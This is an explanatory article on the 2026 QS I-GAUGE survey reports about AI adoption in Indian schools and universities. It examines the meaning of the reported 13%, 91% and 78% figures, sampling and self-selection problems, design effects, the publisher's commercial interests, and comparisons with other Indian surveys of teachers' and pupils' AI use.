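# The 2026 QS I-GAUGE reports on AI in Indian schools and universities

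## What did QS I-GAUGE publish, and what did it find?

In August 2026, QS I-GAUGE, a private body that rates Indian schools, colleges and universities, published two survey reports on artificial intelligence (AI) in Indian education. The first is based on a survey of schoolteachers, and the second on a survey of faculty, the teaching staff of colleges and universities. Most news coverage focused on three figures. In the school report, 13% of schools have advanced, system-wide AI integration, and 91% of teachers want clear boundaries for students' use of AI. In the faculty report, 78% of faculty fear that overuse will weaken students' independent thinking.

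### The publisher and its ratings

QS I-GAUGE has close ties to QS Quacquarelli Symonds, the London company that compiles the QS World University Rankings. QS I-GAUGE scores each institution on a fixed list of criteria and converts the total into a grade, so any number of institutions can receive the same grade, unlike in a ranking.

QS I-GAUGE grades colleges and universities from Bronze to Diamond+. *QS I∙GAUGE College and University Ratings* lists seven primary and five secondary indicators, including teaching, employability and research, on TopUniversities, QS's website for prospective students. The QS Intelligence Unit in London supervises the assessments, which QS I-GAUGE repeats every three years. Each institution also gets a confidential report on its strengths and what it should improve.

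Schools have a separate rating, with seven core and two advanced criteria and a scale from Bronze to Platinum+. According to QS I-GAUGE's *School Rating*, an analyst briefs a contact person at the school, then collects surveys of students, teachers and parents, along with data the school supplies about itself. Reviewers in India and the London unit check the result before the school receives its scorecard and badges.

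The AI reports stand outside this scheme. They rest on a short online questionnaire, with no analyst assigned to each school.

### From questionnaire to headline

The survey opened in June 2026. According to the launch notice, published on 17 June as Education21's *QS I-GAUGE Launches Nationwide AI Adoption Survey for Schools and Higher Education* (2026), the survey had separate web links for school staff and faculty, would take about ten minutes and would be confidential. QS I-GAUGE wanted national data on the opportunities and difficulties of AI and on the support institutions need. Its managing director, Ravin Nair, said that policies and training programmes depend on knowing how educators see AI, as reported in EducationWorld's *QS I-GAUGE launches nationwide AI adoption survey for educators*.

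Both reports are dated 18 August, two months after the launch notice. QS I-GAUGE then held its *National Summit on AI in Indian Education* in Gandhinagar, Gujarat, on 20 August for higher education and 21 August for schools. It promised participants help with AI policies, redesigning assessment and "institutional benchmarking". The summit had sponsors and included awards for institutions that QS I-GAUGE had rated, so the reports came out in a week when their publisher also had services to promote.

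The findings reached the general public on 24 August through the Press Trust of India (PTI), a news agency whose stories many Indian papers reprint, as Telangana Today did in *Only 13 per cent schools achieve system-wide AI integration in India* (2026). QS I-GAUGE's web pages for the two reports, *AI integration in school education* (2026) and *AI adoption in Indian higher education* (2026), give the title, the date and the number of institutions and states. The numbers of respondents and all the percentages quoted from the reports come from PTI's account. PTI quoted several passages but not the survey questions, so the percentages can be interpreted only from those passages and PTI's paraphrases.

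| | School report | Faculty report |
|---|---|---|
| Subtitle | Teacher perspective report 2026 | Faculty perspective 2026 |
| Responses | 1,209 teachers | 1,118 faculty responses |
| Institutions | 71 schools | 146 colleges and universities |
| Spread | 21 states and union territories | 27 states and union territories |
| Figures in the news | 13% and 91% | 78% |

Both surveys reached well over half of India's 36 states and union territories. The school survey averaged about 17 teachers per school, while the faculty survey averaged fewer than eight responses per institution.

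Newspapers did not clearly distinguish the two reports. PTI's text attributes the faculty findings to "another" report, but the summary at the top of Free Press Journal's *India’s AI Education Push Faces Readiness Gap* mentions only one QS I-GAUGE report before giving the 78% figure for higher education. Its headline also describes schools with "advanced, system-wide" integration as having "fully integrated" AI, a stronger claim than the one in PTI's text.

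### India's schools and examination boards

The launch notice invited staff from private aided, private unaided, international, trust-run and government-aided schools. It did not list schools run directly by a public authority.

In its annual statistics, the Ministry of Education sorts most schools into three groups: government, government-aided and private unaided. A public authority, usually a state government or a local body, runs a government school. Government-aided schools have private managers but receive public money, mostly for salaries. Private unaided schools rely on fees and other private income, and the ministry calls them "recognised" if they have official permission to operate. The other labels in the notice can apply to schools in more than one of these groups. A charitable trust can run an aided or an unaided school, and "international" usually describes the curriculum.

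The figures come from the Unified District Information System for Education Plus (UDISE+), a ministry database that works as a yearly school census. Free Press Journal's *UDISE+ 2025-26* gives 1.467 million schools, 247.2 million pupils and 10.3 million teachers for 2025-26. Careers360's *UDISE+ 2025-26* gives 1,005,245 government schools. These make up 68.54% of all schools, and aided schools another 5.4%, according to Business Standard's *Number of schools shrinks by over 84,000 in India in eight years* (2026).

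Government schools taught 118.9 million children in 2025-26 and recognised private unaided schools taught 98.9 million, according to figures PTI published through ThePrint. Government schools therefore have slightly less than half of the pupils, although they make up more than two thirds of all schools, and private unaided schools have 40%. The latest share found for aided schools is 10% of pupils in 2024-25, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis*. That year, 51% of teachers worked in government schools and 7% in aided ones.

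Private schools' share of pupils is growing. Private unaided schools had 35.4% of pupils in 2018-19, according to Jadhav's *Why 4 in 10 Indian children go to private schools*. Between 2023-24 and 2025-26, government schools lost nearly 8.6 million pupils and private unaided schools gained more than 8.8 million. Even so, a survey notice that names only privately managed schools leaves out the schools that have about half of India's pupils and teachers.

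Many Indian schools are also very small. The census totals work out to an average of seven teachers per school, and the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, counts 100,843 schools with a single teacher. On average, each school in QS I-GAUGE's survey supplied more than twice as many respondents as the average Indian school has staff.

Indian schools are also divided by examination board. A board affiliates schools, sets the syllabus for the upper classes and holds the public examinations at the end of classes 10 and 12, when pupils are about 16 and 18. The Central Board of Secondary Education (CBSE) is the largest national board. Most states have their own boards, and some private schools follow the Council for the Indian School Certificate Examinations or a foreign curriculum such as the International Baccalaureate. A school's board is separate from its ownership, and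 CBSE affiliates both government schools and expensive private ones. If a board adds AI to a syllabus, or rules on the use of AI in project work that counts towards a certificate, thousands of schools have to follow.

QS I-GAUGE opened its survey to schools of every board. PTI describes the 71 that took part as K-12 institutions, which teach kindergarten to class 12. The age range matters for any discussion of "student use" because a sensible rule for a 17-year-old's essay would not suit a child who is learning to read. India's National Education Policy of 2020 divides schooling into foundational (ages 3 to 8), preparatory (8 to 11), middle (11 to 14) and secondary (14 to 18) stages.

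### What generative AI does in a classroom

Schools have used computer programs for decades to set drills and mark multiple-choice tests. The recent worry, and much of the recent enthusiasm, is about generative AI, which is software such as ChatGPT or Gemini that produces text, images or code on request.

The text programs run on a large language model. Its developers train it on a very large amount of text until it can predict well which word, or piece of a word, comes next. They then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people find useful. When a pupil types a question, the program composes a reply piece by piece, computing each piece from the question and the reply so far. Many versions can also search the web, but they still compose the reply as new text. The same question can therefore produce different answers, and an answer can be wrong even if it reads smoothly.

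A teacher might use such a program to turn one reading passage into three versions of rising difficulty, or to draft a letter to parents. *Ready or not*, from New Zealand's government school reviewer, the Education Review Office, lists drafting and communications as school leaders' own most common use (80%), followed by summarising information (70%) and creating learning resources (66%). Much of this is office work, and QS I-GAUGE's survey also covered administration as well as teaching and assessment, so "AI integration" in a school need not mean that pupils use the software.

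In a survey of low-income households in ten Indian states, 96% of the children who used generative AI used it for school-linked learning, ThePrint reported. Pupils can ask the same program for a hint, a simpler explanation or a finished essay, and it will usually supply the essay as easily as the hint. A teacher who sees only the submitted work can't reliably tell which one the pupil requested. Later disputes about rules and thinking skills both start from this problem.

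### What the schoolteachers reported

The 13% figure refers to the top of a seven-stage readiness scale, whose lowest stage is no readiness at all. Telangana Today quotes the school report as saying that the scale shows "a fragmented landscape". PTI presents the 13% as a share of schools, although teachers answered the questions.

School leaders appear far more committed to AI than the 13% would suggest. Among teachers, 88% said their leadership regards AI as vital to an education fit for the future, and 86% said their school was prepared to offer structured training. These figures are teachers' reports of other people's attitudes and intentions, and they don't show whether schools have run any training. They are consistent with a low share of schools at the top stage, because leaders can consider AI vital before their schools have the necessary equipment and trained staff.

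Ninety-one percent of the teachers thought it necessary for schools to set clear parameters for students' use of AI in academic work. Few teachers would want to reject that statement, since the alternative is to have no clear boundaries. The figure also doesn't measure how many schools lack rules, because a teacher whose school already has a good policy could agree as readily as one whose school has none. It does show that hardly any of these teachers would leave the matter to each pupil's judgement. The statement was about rules set by schools, so the figure doesn't measure support for a national law.

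The school report also covers parents' concerns, as reported by teachers. Teachers named data privacy and "cognitive dependence" as leading concerns of parents, each at 77%, with increased screen time at 76%. Cognitive dependence is another term for over-reliance, in which pupils let AI do thinking they were meant to practise. The three shares add up to far more than 100%, so teachers could evidently name several concerns, and the one-point gap is too small to rank them. No parents filled in the questionnaire, and teachers know parents' views largely from the parents who speak to them. The result is therefore better evidence of what teachers hear from parents than of what Indian parents in general believe.

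The 77% reflects what schoolteachers believe parents fear for children, while the 78% in the faculty report is the share of college and university faculty who are themselves concerned that heavy reliance on AI tools will reduce their students' independent thinking and problem-solving. The students in the two groups can differ in age by fifteen years or more. The similar figures suggest that the worry is widespread, but neither survey tested students' thinking, so they don't show whether it is justified.

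Ashwin Fernandes, who chairs QS India and is a vice president of QS Quacquarelli Symonds, gave PTI the publisher's interpretation. He said the goal should be "not simply greater AI adoption, but responsible AI capability". He tied this to India's ambition to create AI technology as well as consume it, and predicted that the leading institutions would be those that combine innovation with inclusion, academic integrity and human judgement. His remarks about integrity and judgement are broadly consistent with the 91% and 78% figures. But the surveys didn't compare institutions that adopted AI with those that held back, and Fernandes assumes that institutions should adopt it. He and Nair had already described AI as one of the greatest opportunities to transform education in their welcome message for the Gandhinagar summit.

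## What does "13% of schools" measure, and does it hold for India?

The 13% figure is most likely the share of teachers who answered the survey and placed their own school at the top of QS I-GAUGE's readiness scale, although the headlines present it as a share of schools. Either way, it isn't an estimate for India, because the respondents volunteered and the survey may have included no government schools.

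### The seven readiness stages

PTI's story, as Telangana Today printed it, gives a percentage for each of the seven stages. The percentages add up to 100, so each answer evidently fell into a single stage. The story doesn't list the stages from lowest to highest, so the order below is inferred from their names.

| Readiness stage (order inferred) | Share | Share at this stage or higher |
|---|---|---|
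| Advanced, system-wide integration | 13% | 13% |
| Structured implementation | 25% | 38% |
| Partial implementation | 14% | 52% |
| Pilot | 5% | 57% |
| Exploration | 25% | 82% |
| Awareness | 15% | 97% |
| No readiness | 3% | 100% |

The three stages beyond a pilot total 52% under any plausible ordering, although parts of this order are arguable. Exploration might come before awareness, for example. "More than half of schools have moved past AI pilots" would have been as accurate a headline as PTI's. So would "Four in ten schools have got no further than exploring AI", since 43% of the answers fall into the three lowest stages.

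The school report's own wording is closer to the gloomier reading. In the passage PTI quotes, it says "only" 25% of schools have "initiated structured AI implementation". But schools with advanced, system-wide integration must have done so too, which brings the total to 38%. The passage also omits the 14% at partial implementation.

The scale also mixes readiness, which is the ability to use AI well, with implementation and integration, which describe how much a school already uses it. A primary school with good computers and trained staff might consider AI and decide to keep it out of its classrooms. That school would be ready, but none of the seven labels would fit it. A teacher there would have to choose a low stage, because on this scale more AI use means more progress.

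### What the top stage means

Neither PTI's story nor the QS I-GAUGE page offering the report defines "advanced, system-wide integration". The phrase could cover all the departments of one school or all the schools run by one trust, and it could refer to pupils using AI in lessons or to the office using it for timetables and letters. Each teacher therefore has to decide what it means. The top stage might be chosen both by a teacher whose school has bought a chatbot licence for every member of staff and by one whose school has rewritten its syllabus around AI.

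Depending on the definition, the same survey of American principals could put "AI integration" at 90% of schools or at less than a quarter. Campos and Singleton (2026), in *AI Diffusion Gaps*, surveyed 1,254 school principals in the United States between December 2025 and February 2026. Ninety percent said teachers at their school had been using generative AI by June 2025, and about 64% said staff had received some training in it by then. But 58% had no written policy on generative AI, and 76% had no licence or contract for AI tutoring. In 88% of schools, AI never or very rarely replaced whole-class teaching.

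To avoid this problem, Campos and Singleton built an index from seven components:

- whether the school has a written AI policy, and how much the policy covers
- how far the school encourages students to use AI
- whether teachers use it
- how many kinds of task the principal uses it for
- how much integration the principal expects in future
- whether AI tutoring is available
- whether staff have had training in AI

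Campos and Singleton put the seven components on a common scale, averaged them and rescaled the result so that the average school scores zero and one unit equals one standard deviation, a measure of how widely schools differ. The index shows which schools are ahead of others, but it can't show what share of schools is "advanced", because the scale has no fixed point at which integration is complete. Its advantage is that readers can see the components and object to them, for instance by asking why expected future integration should count towards integration today. Campos and Singleton also recalculated the index with each component left out in turn, and the differences they had found between types of school remained.

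A respondent's enthusiasm for AI can also affect their answer to a single question about their school's stage. In the American survey, principals of schools one standard deviation higher on the index were 11.7 percentage points more likely to report positive effects of AI on learning. Campos and Singleton take this as a sign that principals find AI more useful where policies and training support it. Alternatively, principals who like AI may give more favourable answers to both kinds of question. An Indian teacher who is excited about AI could likewise choose a higher stage than a sceptical colleague at the same school.

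When QS I-GAUGE rates a school, it asks for evidence, and it accepts items such as photographs and policy documents only on the school's letterhead with details of an authorised signatory, according to the FAQ on its website. The launch notices for the AI survey mention no such evidence, so the 13% figure rests on a much lower standard of proof than a school's rating badge.

### Schools or teachers?

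PTI and the passages it quotes both refer to "schools", but the reported percentages suggest a different unit. Three of the 71 schools would be 4.2% and four would be 5.6%, which round to 4% and 6%, so no whole number of schools gives the 5% reported for the pilot stage.

Even if QS I-GAUGE could assign a stage to only some of the 71 schools, no number of schools up to 71 can produce the whole published list by ordinary rounding. The list includes 13%, 14% and 15%. With 66 schools or fewer, the possible percentages are too far apart to produce all three. With 67 or 68, no whole number of schools rounds to 14%, and with 69 or 70, none rounds to 15%.

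The percentages could still be shares of schools if someone changed the pilot-stage figure from 4% to 5% to make the total 100%. The other published figures all fit 71 schools: two with no readiness, nine at the top stage, ten at partial implementation, eleven at awareness, and eighteen each at exploration and structured implementation. That leaves three schools, or 4%, for the pilot stage, and the rounded figures then add up to 99%. This fit is weak evidence, because about 70% of all whole percentages are possible with 71 schools, so several would match by chance.

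The figures need no adjustment if they count teachers. With 1,209 teachers, each answer is worth less than a tenth of a percentage point, so every whole percentage is possible. Counting teachers is also simpler, because colleagues at the same school will sometimes choose different stages, and QS I-GAUGE would need a rule to classify the school, such as taking the most common answer or the head's. PTI mentions no such rule. The report's subtitle, "Teacher perspective report 2026", also fits a count of teachers.

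Thirteen percent of 1,209 is about 157 teachers. At an average of 17 respondents per school, these could be all the respondents from nine schools, which would put about 13% of the participating schools at the top stage, where AI runs through the whole institution. They could also be two or three people in each of the 71 schools, in which case most respondents at every school would not place their school at that stage. The published figure is consistent with both.

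A count of teachers also gives more weight to schools with more respondents. A school with 60 would affect the result twenty times as much as one with three. PTI reports only the totals, and the 71 schools may have contributed very unequal numbers of teachers.

Campos and Singleton avoided both difficulties by asking one principal per school. They had 1,254 respondents, close to QS I-GAUGE's 1,209, but covered almost eighteen times as many schools. Each school's result depends on one person, who may not know what happens in every classroom, but this method is still better for estimating the share of schools.

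### Who chose to answer

Whichever unit QS I-GAUGE used, the respondents were a self-selected sample, meaning they chose to take part rather than being drawn at random. Education21 printed the survey link for any eligible teacher to open, and PTI describes both surveys as "voluntary". The results include only teachers who heard of the survey and were interested enough to spend ten minutes on it, and only schools where someone did so.

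The main problem is how the schools came to be in the sample, rather than how few there are. The 71 schools are about one in 20,000 of India's total, but pollsters routinely estimate opinion in large countries from a thousand or so people. This works if the people are chosen at random, because random selection doesn't favour any type of respondent. When people choose whether to take part, their reasons for answering may be related to the answers they give.

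If teachers at top-stage schools were twice as likely to respond as other teachers, a survey result of 13% would correspond to a true share of about 7%. If they were three times as likely, the true share would be below 5%, and if they were half as likely, it would be 23%. More respondents wouldn't correct this. Even with 100,000 volunteers, the same twofold difference in willingness would produce a result of 13% when the true share was about 7%.

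The launch notice in Education21 lists the kinds of schools invited but leaves out government schools, which employ about half of India's teachers. The omission may be accidental, since the notice also refers to schools "across all educational boards and curricula", and EducationWorld described the survey as open to educators from schools across the country. A government-school teacher who found the link could presumably have filled in the form. Neither QS I-GAUGE's page nor PTI's story breaks down the 71 schools by type, so it is unknown whether any government schools took part.

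If no government-school teachers responded, statistical weighting can't fill the gap, because it works by giving extra influence to respondents from groups that a survey has too few of. Even ten government-school teachers could each be counted many times over, though the estimate would be very unreliable. Suppose the 13% is exactly right for teachers outside government schools. The national figure would then be about 6% if no government-school teacher would choose the top stage, and 13% if they would choose it as often as other teachers.

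Researchers can test for self-selection if they plan for it. Campos and Singleton started from a list of more than 70,000 American public and private schools and sent each principal an individual link, so they knew which schools had not responded and could weight the answers accordingly. They also offered guaranteed payments of randomly assigned amounts, which raised response rates by 35% to 47% compared with no such offer. If reluctant principals' schools had differed from those of keen principals, the results should have shifted as the payments brought in more reluctant principals, but the differences between types of school stayed about the same.

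This design is limited because fewer than 2% of the schools on the list ended up in the sample, and because the published test looked at differences between groups of schools, which can stay the same even when the overall level is wrong. But the design did give Campos and Singleton some evidence about the people who didn't answer. An open link provides no such evidence, because nobody knows who saw it and chose not to respond.

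### Which way the error probably runs

The 13% figure is probably too high for India as a whole. Teachers who had no interest in AI, or no AI at their school, had little reason to answer a survey about it. The survey was also online, so it was easiest to answer in schools with working computers and a good internet connection, and those schools are also the best equipped to use AI.

The average of 17 respondents per school also suggests that in many schools a head or coordinator passed the link round, since that number is hard to reach if teachers come across it by themselves. QS I-GAUGE distributes its rating surveys this way, sending the links to a contact person at the school who passes them on. If the AI survey spread similarly, the sample would favour schools whose managers care about AI or already have dealings with QS I-GAUGE. Teachers whose manager had sent them the link might also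 hesitate to place the school at "no readiness", even with a promise of confidentiality.

Teachers' answers could also make schools look less prepared than they are. Teachers who are unhappy about the lack of equipment or training at their school may be especially eager to say so. Those who know AI well may judge their school more harshly because they can see what is missing. A teacher may also not have heard of their school's ambitious plans.

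The American results suggest that private schools are a poor proxy for advanced ones. Campos and Singleton found that private schools scored 0.39 to 0.44 standard deviations lower on their index than ordinary public schools, and charter schools, which are publicly funded but run themselves, scored 0.23 to 0.33 lower. One explanation they offer is that independence doesn't make up for the support and access to suppliers that a large school district provides. Indian government schools also belong to large, state-run systems. If a state gave all its schools an AI tool and training, they could quickly overtake small private schools.

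But another result from the same study suggests the opposite for India. American schools with more disadvantaged pupils scored lower, by 0.07 to 0.11 standard deviations for each standard deviation of disadvantage, and many of India's poorest pupils attend government schools. The American findings therefore don't establish the direction of the error, which needs further evidence. A separate survey, reported in The New Indian Express' *72 per cent of Karnataka government school teachers positive about AI* (2026), provides some evidence on government schools, but teachers can favour AI without their schools having integrated it.

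The 13% figure is more likely too high than too low, because interest in AI and access to computers both affected who could easily answer. The size of any overestimate is unknown.

### How clustering widens the margin of error

PTI's story gives no margin of error for QS I-GAUGE's figures, though news reports of surveys often include one. A margin of error shows how far a result might differ from the truth through chance in sampling alone. For a random sample of *n* people and a share *p*, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With a share of 13% and 1,209 teachers, the formula gives 1.9 percentage points either way.

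That formula assumes that the answers are independent. Here the teachers came in clusters of about 17 per school, and teachers in the same cluster were describing the same school. Once one teacher has said that a school is at the pilot stage, a second teacher from that school adds less information than a teacher from another school would.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of respondents per school and ρ measures how much more alike answers are within a school than between schools. When ρ is 0, colleagues agree no more often than respondents from different schools, and when it is 1, everyone in a school gives the same answer. Dividing the number of respondents by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. The margin of error grows with the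 square root of the design effect.

If ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + (17 − 1) × 0.2, or 4.2. The 1,209 answers give about as much precision as 287 independent ones, and the margin of error roughly doubles, from 1.9 to 3.9 percentage points. The table gives the results for other values of ρ, using the exact average of 17.03 teachers per school.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Margin on 13% | Range |
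|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1,209 | ±1.9 points | 11.1% to 14.9% |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 287 | ±3.9 points | 9.1% to 16.9% |
| 0.5 | 9.0 | 134 | ±5.7 points | 7.3% to 18.7% |
| 1 | 17.0 | 71 | ±7.8 points | 5.2% to 20.8% |

QS I-GAUGE could calculate the actual ρ from its data, but PTI's story doesn't give it. It should be high for a question about the school itself, because teachers who see the same equipment and follow the same policies should give similar answers. A low ρ would narrow the margin of error, making the 13% a more precise estimate of the share of teachers. But it would also make the figure less reliable as a measure of schools, since colleagues who disagree widely about their school's stage can't be measuring it well. The table also assumes equal numbers of respondents in each school, and unequal numbers would usually widen the margins further.

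These margins cover only the error from random sampling, not from self-selection, and this sample wasn't random. It would therefore be misleading to give the figure for India as "13%, plus or minus 3.9 points". That range would be right only if the survey had drawn 71 schools at random and heard from about 17 randomly chosen teachers in each. The table is useful mainly as a minimum for the error, since the result could easily be four or five points off even if self-selection had caused no error.

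Some other survey reports give more detail about their samples. Morning Consult's *AI Readiness in U.S. Schools* (2026), commissioned by the technology company IBM, covers 1,019 American school educators and gives the size of each subgroup. Its margin of error is 3 points for all educators and 6 points for the 261 high school educators. Readers can check that these margins match the formula for a random sample. Like the margins above, they therefore leave out any error from people's willingness to take part, but readers can see how many answers each percentage is based on.

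### The publisher's commercial interest

QS I-GAUGE earns money from the kind of institution it surveyed. Schools that want a rating discuss the price with its sales team, according to the QS I-GAUGE website, which refers to rated institutions as clients. A rated school may use its badges in advertising for two years, after which it must contact the sales team and go through a new audit to keep them. QS I-GAUGE publishes a result only with the school's consent, so a school that dislikes its grade can keep it private.

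The ratings serve partly as advertising. QS I-GAUGE's *India’s First Nationwide Education Rating System* (2022) has a section on the rating as "a Tool for Institutional Branding". On its home page, the company promises that badges help in "attracting aspiring students" and says it has assessed more than 350 institutions. It is unknown how many of the 71 schools in the AI survey were among them. If many were, the sample would lean towards schools that can pay for a rating and care about their public image.

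Its London partner, QS, offers a product closer to the survey's subject, the *AI Capability Assessment*. It compares a university's use of AI with that of its peers, provides a plan for improvement and awards an official badge. QS stresses on the product page that the assessment "isn't a ranking". QS also gives away the framework behind it, which it developed with Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business AWS and several universities, and presents the assessment as the next step for universities that have read the framework. Both are for higher education only. For schools, the clearer commercial link is to the ordinary ratings and to events such as the Gandhinagar summit.

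QS I-GAUGE has also certified readiness before. During the pandemic it introduced E-LEAD, a one-year certificate for colleges and universities that could show they were ready to teach online. An institution needed at least 120 points to earn it. A school version for AI would be an obvious extension, but QS I-GAUGE hasn't announced one in connection with the survey.

The survey results suit a business of this kind, because leaders who consider AI vital but whose schools mostly haven't integrated it are promising customers for advice and assessment. The publisher also describes the results in the terms that the group uses to promote its services. According to the school report, the readiness figures show "a fragmented landscape". On its product page for universities, QS describes internal AI efforts as "often fragmented", and QS I-GAUGE promised that its summit would help institutions move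 on from "fragmented AI adoption". This repetition isn't evidence that anyone altered the numbers.

QS I-GAUGE assigns each audit its own research analyst and keeps its sales team out of communication about the audit, "to ensure an honest and unbiased audit process". These are sensible safeguards against a salesperson promising a school a good grade, but they apply to ratings, and the launch notices don't mention a similar separation for the AI survey. The more relevant risk for a survey is that the publisher can influence the result through the choice of questions, the labels on a scale and the figures it puts first, even if every answer is genuine.

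A commercial interest is a reason to check a result, but not to reject it. IBM, which sells AI systems, also had an interest in the American survey it commissioned. Readers could check the 13% far more easily if QS I-GAUGE published the exact question, the definitions of the seven stages and an anonymous table with the number of answers per school. The table would show whether the 13% counts teachers or schools and provide the missing value of ρ.

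### What the survey can still support

The Indian schoolteachers interested enough to answer the survey described everything from no readiness to advanced integration, and no stage had more than a quarter of the responses. This makes it hard to argue that all Indian schools are embracing AI, or that none are. Exploration or below accounts for 43% of responses, and if the sample favours schools that are ahead, that share would be higher in other schools.

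Very lopsided results are also less vulnerable to self-selection than the 13%. A twofold difference in willingness to respond could nearly halve the 13%. But if only half of all teachers wanted clear boundaries, they would have to be ten times as likely to respond as other teachers to produce the reported 91%. That is hard to believe, though the 91% may well be somewhat too high.

The results could also serve as a baseline if QS I-GAUGE repeats the survey with the same questions. Suppose the share at the top stage rises from 13% to 17% in 2027, in a new group of 71 schools of similar size. With ρ at 0.2, the margin of error on the change would be about 5.8 points, so the increase could be due to chance in which schools took part. Following the same schools would measure change more reliably, though still only for those schools.

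## What do other surveys show about AI in Indian schools?

In other surveys of Indian teachers, the share who use AI ranges from about a quarter to nearly three-quarters. These results don't contradict QS I-GAUGE's 13%, because they count people who use AI, while the 13% describes how far schools have adopted it. The other surveys also cover government-school teachers and pupils, two groups that are missing or uncertain in QS I-GAUGE's data.

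### How many teachers use AI?

The best-sampled figure comes from the Bharat Survey for EdTech, conducted in person in ten states between July 2025 and January 2026. "EdTech" here means any use of technology for teaching or learning, including YouTube and WhatsApp. Central Square Foundation, an Indian education non-profit, ran the survey with support from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. The consultancy Dalberg led the research and calls this edition BaSE 2.0.

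Central Square Foundation's *Bharat Survey for EdTech 2025* (2026) interviewed 2,500 teachers, 250 in each state it covered. About two-thirds of them were from government schools. In each state, the researchers randomly selected districts, then areas within them, then 125 villages and urban wards. They picked one school at random in each village or ward and interviewed up to two of its full-time teachers.

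Eighty-seven percent of the teachers use EdTech, and 51% of those who do use generative AI for teaching or other school work. That is about 45% of all the teachers.

Even in this sample, teachers did not all have the same chance of selection. The sample includes at most two teachers from each school, regardless of its size, so teachers at small schools were more likely to be selected. It also includes as many teachers from Mizoram, one of India's smallest states, as from Uttar Pradesh, the most populous. But teachers could not add themselves to the sample by opening a link that interested them.

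A survey by CENTA, the Centre for Teacher Accreditation, found a much higher figure. More than 70% of the about 5,000 teachers surveyed use AI tools in their teaching, according to CIO&Leader's *Over 70% of Indian Teachers Now Use AI Tools, But Misconceptions Persist*. CENTA offers teachers a certificate in "AI in Teaching", and its founder concluded from the results that teachers urgently need structured training.

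The growth of AI can't explain why CENTA's figure is higher, because CENTA's survey came first. *AI in classrooms* (Dubey, 2025) reported the survey's results on 30 July 2025, when the Bharat interviews had barely begun. Self-selection is a better explanation, since CENTA's survey has a public link. If teachers who use AI were three times as likely to respond as those who don't, a true share of 45% would appear as 71%.

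JanAI's survey, published in September 2026, gives a much lower figure. The New Indian Express reported that 26% of the 797 government-school teachers surveyed use AI regularly, although 72% feel positive about AI in education. The teachers came from four states (Karnataka, Uttar Pradesh, Jharkhand and Maharashtra), though the newspaper calls the survey national.

The word "regularly" may explain much of the difference from the Bharat survey, which counts occasional users who might not say they use AI regularly. Of the teachers who use AI in that survey, 61% use it every day and about 90% use it at least several times a week, or 27% and 40% of all teachers. If JanAI's respondents took "regularly" to mean daily, the two surveys nearly agree.

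A five-country study by WISE, an education initiative of Qatar Foundation, and the University of Southern California (USC) adds little about AI in Indian schools. It combined surveys and interviews with teachers in Qatar, Colombia, India, the Philippines and the United States, according to WISE's *Perceptions and Pathways to AI Integration* (2025). *How Generative AI is Reshaping Learning, Agency, and Equity in Higher Education* (Aguilar, 2026) counts 1,401 teachers, including 316 in India. An earlier USC report gives more than 1,500, according to its abstract, reproduced in *How Students and Teachers Worldwide are Adapting to AI* (Price, 2025). About 27% of the teachers used AI every week to prepare lessons, according to Briefly's *AI is infiltrating the classroom*, but that figure combines all five countries.

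At the other extreme, all 20 teachers interviewed for *Teaching and learning with AI* (2025) used AI. They were volunteers from two private schools in the Delhi region, interviewed between August and December 2024. A sample like this can't show what percentage of other teachers use AI, but the interviews show how teachers use it, which questionnaires rarely do.

| Survey | Who answered | How they came to take part | Use of AI |
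|---|---|---|---|
| Bharat survey, 2025–26 | 2,500 teachers in ten states | Random selection, interviews in person | 45% use it for school work |
| CENTA, 2025 | Over 5,000 teachers | Public link | Over 70% use it in teaching |
| JanAI, 2026 | 797 government-school teachers in four states | Unclear | 26% use it regularly |
| WISE and USC, 2025 | 1,400 to 1,500 teachers in five countries, 316 of them in India | Unclear | 27% prepare lessons with it weekly (all countries) |
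| Delhi interviews, 2024 | 20 teachers at two private schools | Volunteers | All 20 |

### Are government schools behind?

Central Square Foundation's *Bharat Survey for EdTech 2025* found that government-school teachers were more likely to use AI than private-school teachers. Among teachers who use EdTech, 68% in government-aided schools, 51% in government schools and about 40% in private schools use generative AI. Awareness follows the same order, at 93%, 84% and 73%, according to the survey's short summary. The figure for aided schools is the least certain because only about a tenth of the teachers work in one.

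This result rules out the argument that the 13% is too high for India because government-school teachers hardly use AI. But the schools themselves could still be far behind in adopting it. JanAI found teachers using AI even in schools without a computer lab, often on their own phones.

The private schools in the Bharat survey are also mostly cheap. In its household sample, 86% of private and aided pupils pay no more than ₹1,000 a month. The two Delhi schools charge between ₹125,000 and ₹165,000 a year, more than ten times as much per month. Both kinds of school count as private, so a comparison between government and private schools depends heavily on which private schools a survey includes. The schools in CENTA's survey ranged from free to more than ₹25,000 a month, so an average across them doesn't describe the free schools or the most expensive ones well.

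### How many pupils use AI?

The Bharat survey is the only one of the five to measure children's use of AI. Interviewers visited 12,500 households and asked about one randomly chosen child in each. Parents answered for children aged 6 to 13, and children aged 14 to 18 answered for themselves. The survey excluded children at the most expensive private schools.

As with the teachers, the published AI figure covers only children who use EdTech. Of the 63% who do, 35% use generative AI for learning, which is about 22% of all children. That share rises from about 12% in classes 1 to 5 to about 35% in classes 11 and 12. Some younger children may use AI without their parents knowing, so the true figures may be higher.

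Among children who use EdTech, 39% in towns and cities use AI, compared with 32% in villages. The gap by mother's literacy is larger: 36% of those with literate mothers use AI, compared with 21% of those whose mothers can't read or write. Children's use doesn't differ significantly between types of school, though teachers' use does.

Children evidently don't depend on their schools to find these tools. Friends or classmates introduced 68% of the young users to AI, while 46% heard about it from a school or teacher. A school that has made no decision about AI can therefore have many pupils who use it every week, and a ban may not reduce that number.

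Of the children who use AI, 73% use it for "practice and doubt solving". This category includes both asking for an explanation of a lesson and completing and submitting homework, so the survey doesn't show how much of their schoolwork these children still do themselves.

### Individual use and institutional adoption

A school can be at an early readiness stage even if most of its teachers use AI. Suppose a school has 40 teachers and 28 of them use AI, matching CENTA's figure of 70%. An English teacher drafts pupil profiles with it, a history teacher asks it for picture-based exam questions, and a science teacher makes slides. All 28 taught themselves. One forbids pupils to use AI for homework, while another teaches them to edit what AI writes. The school has bought no AI software, trained nobody to use AI and written no rules about it.

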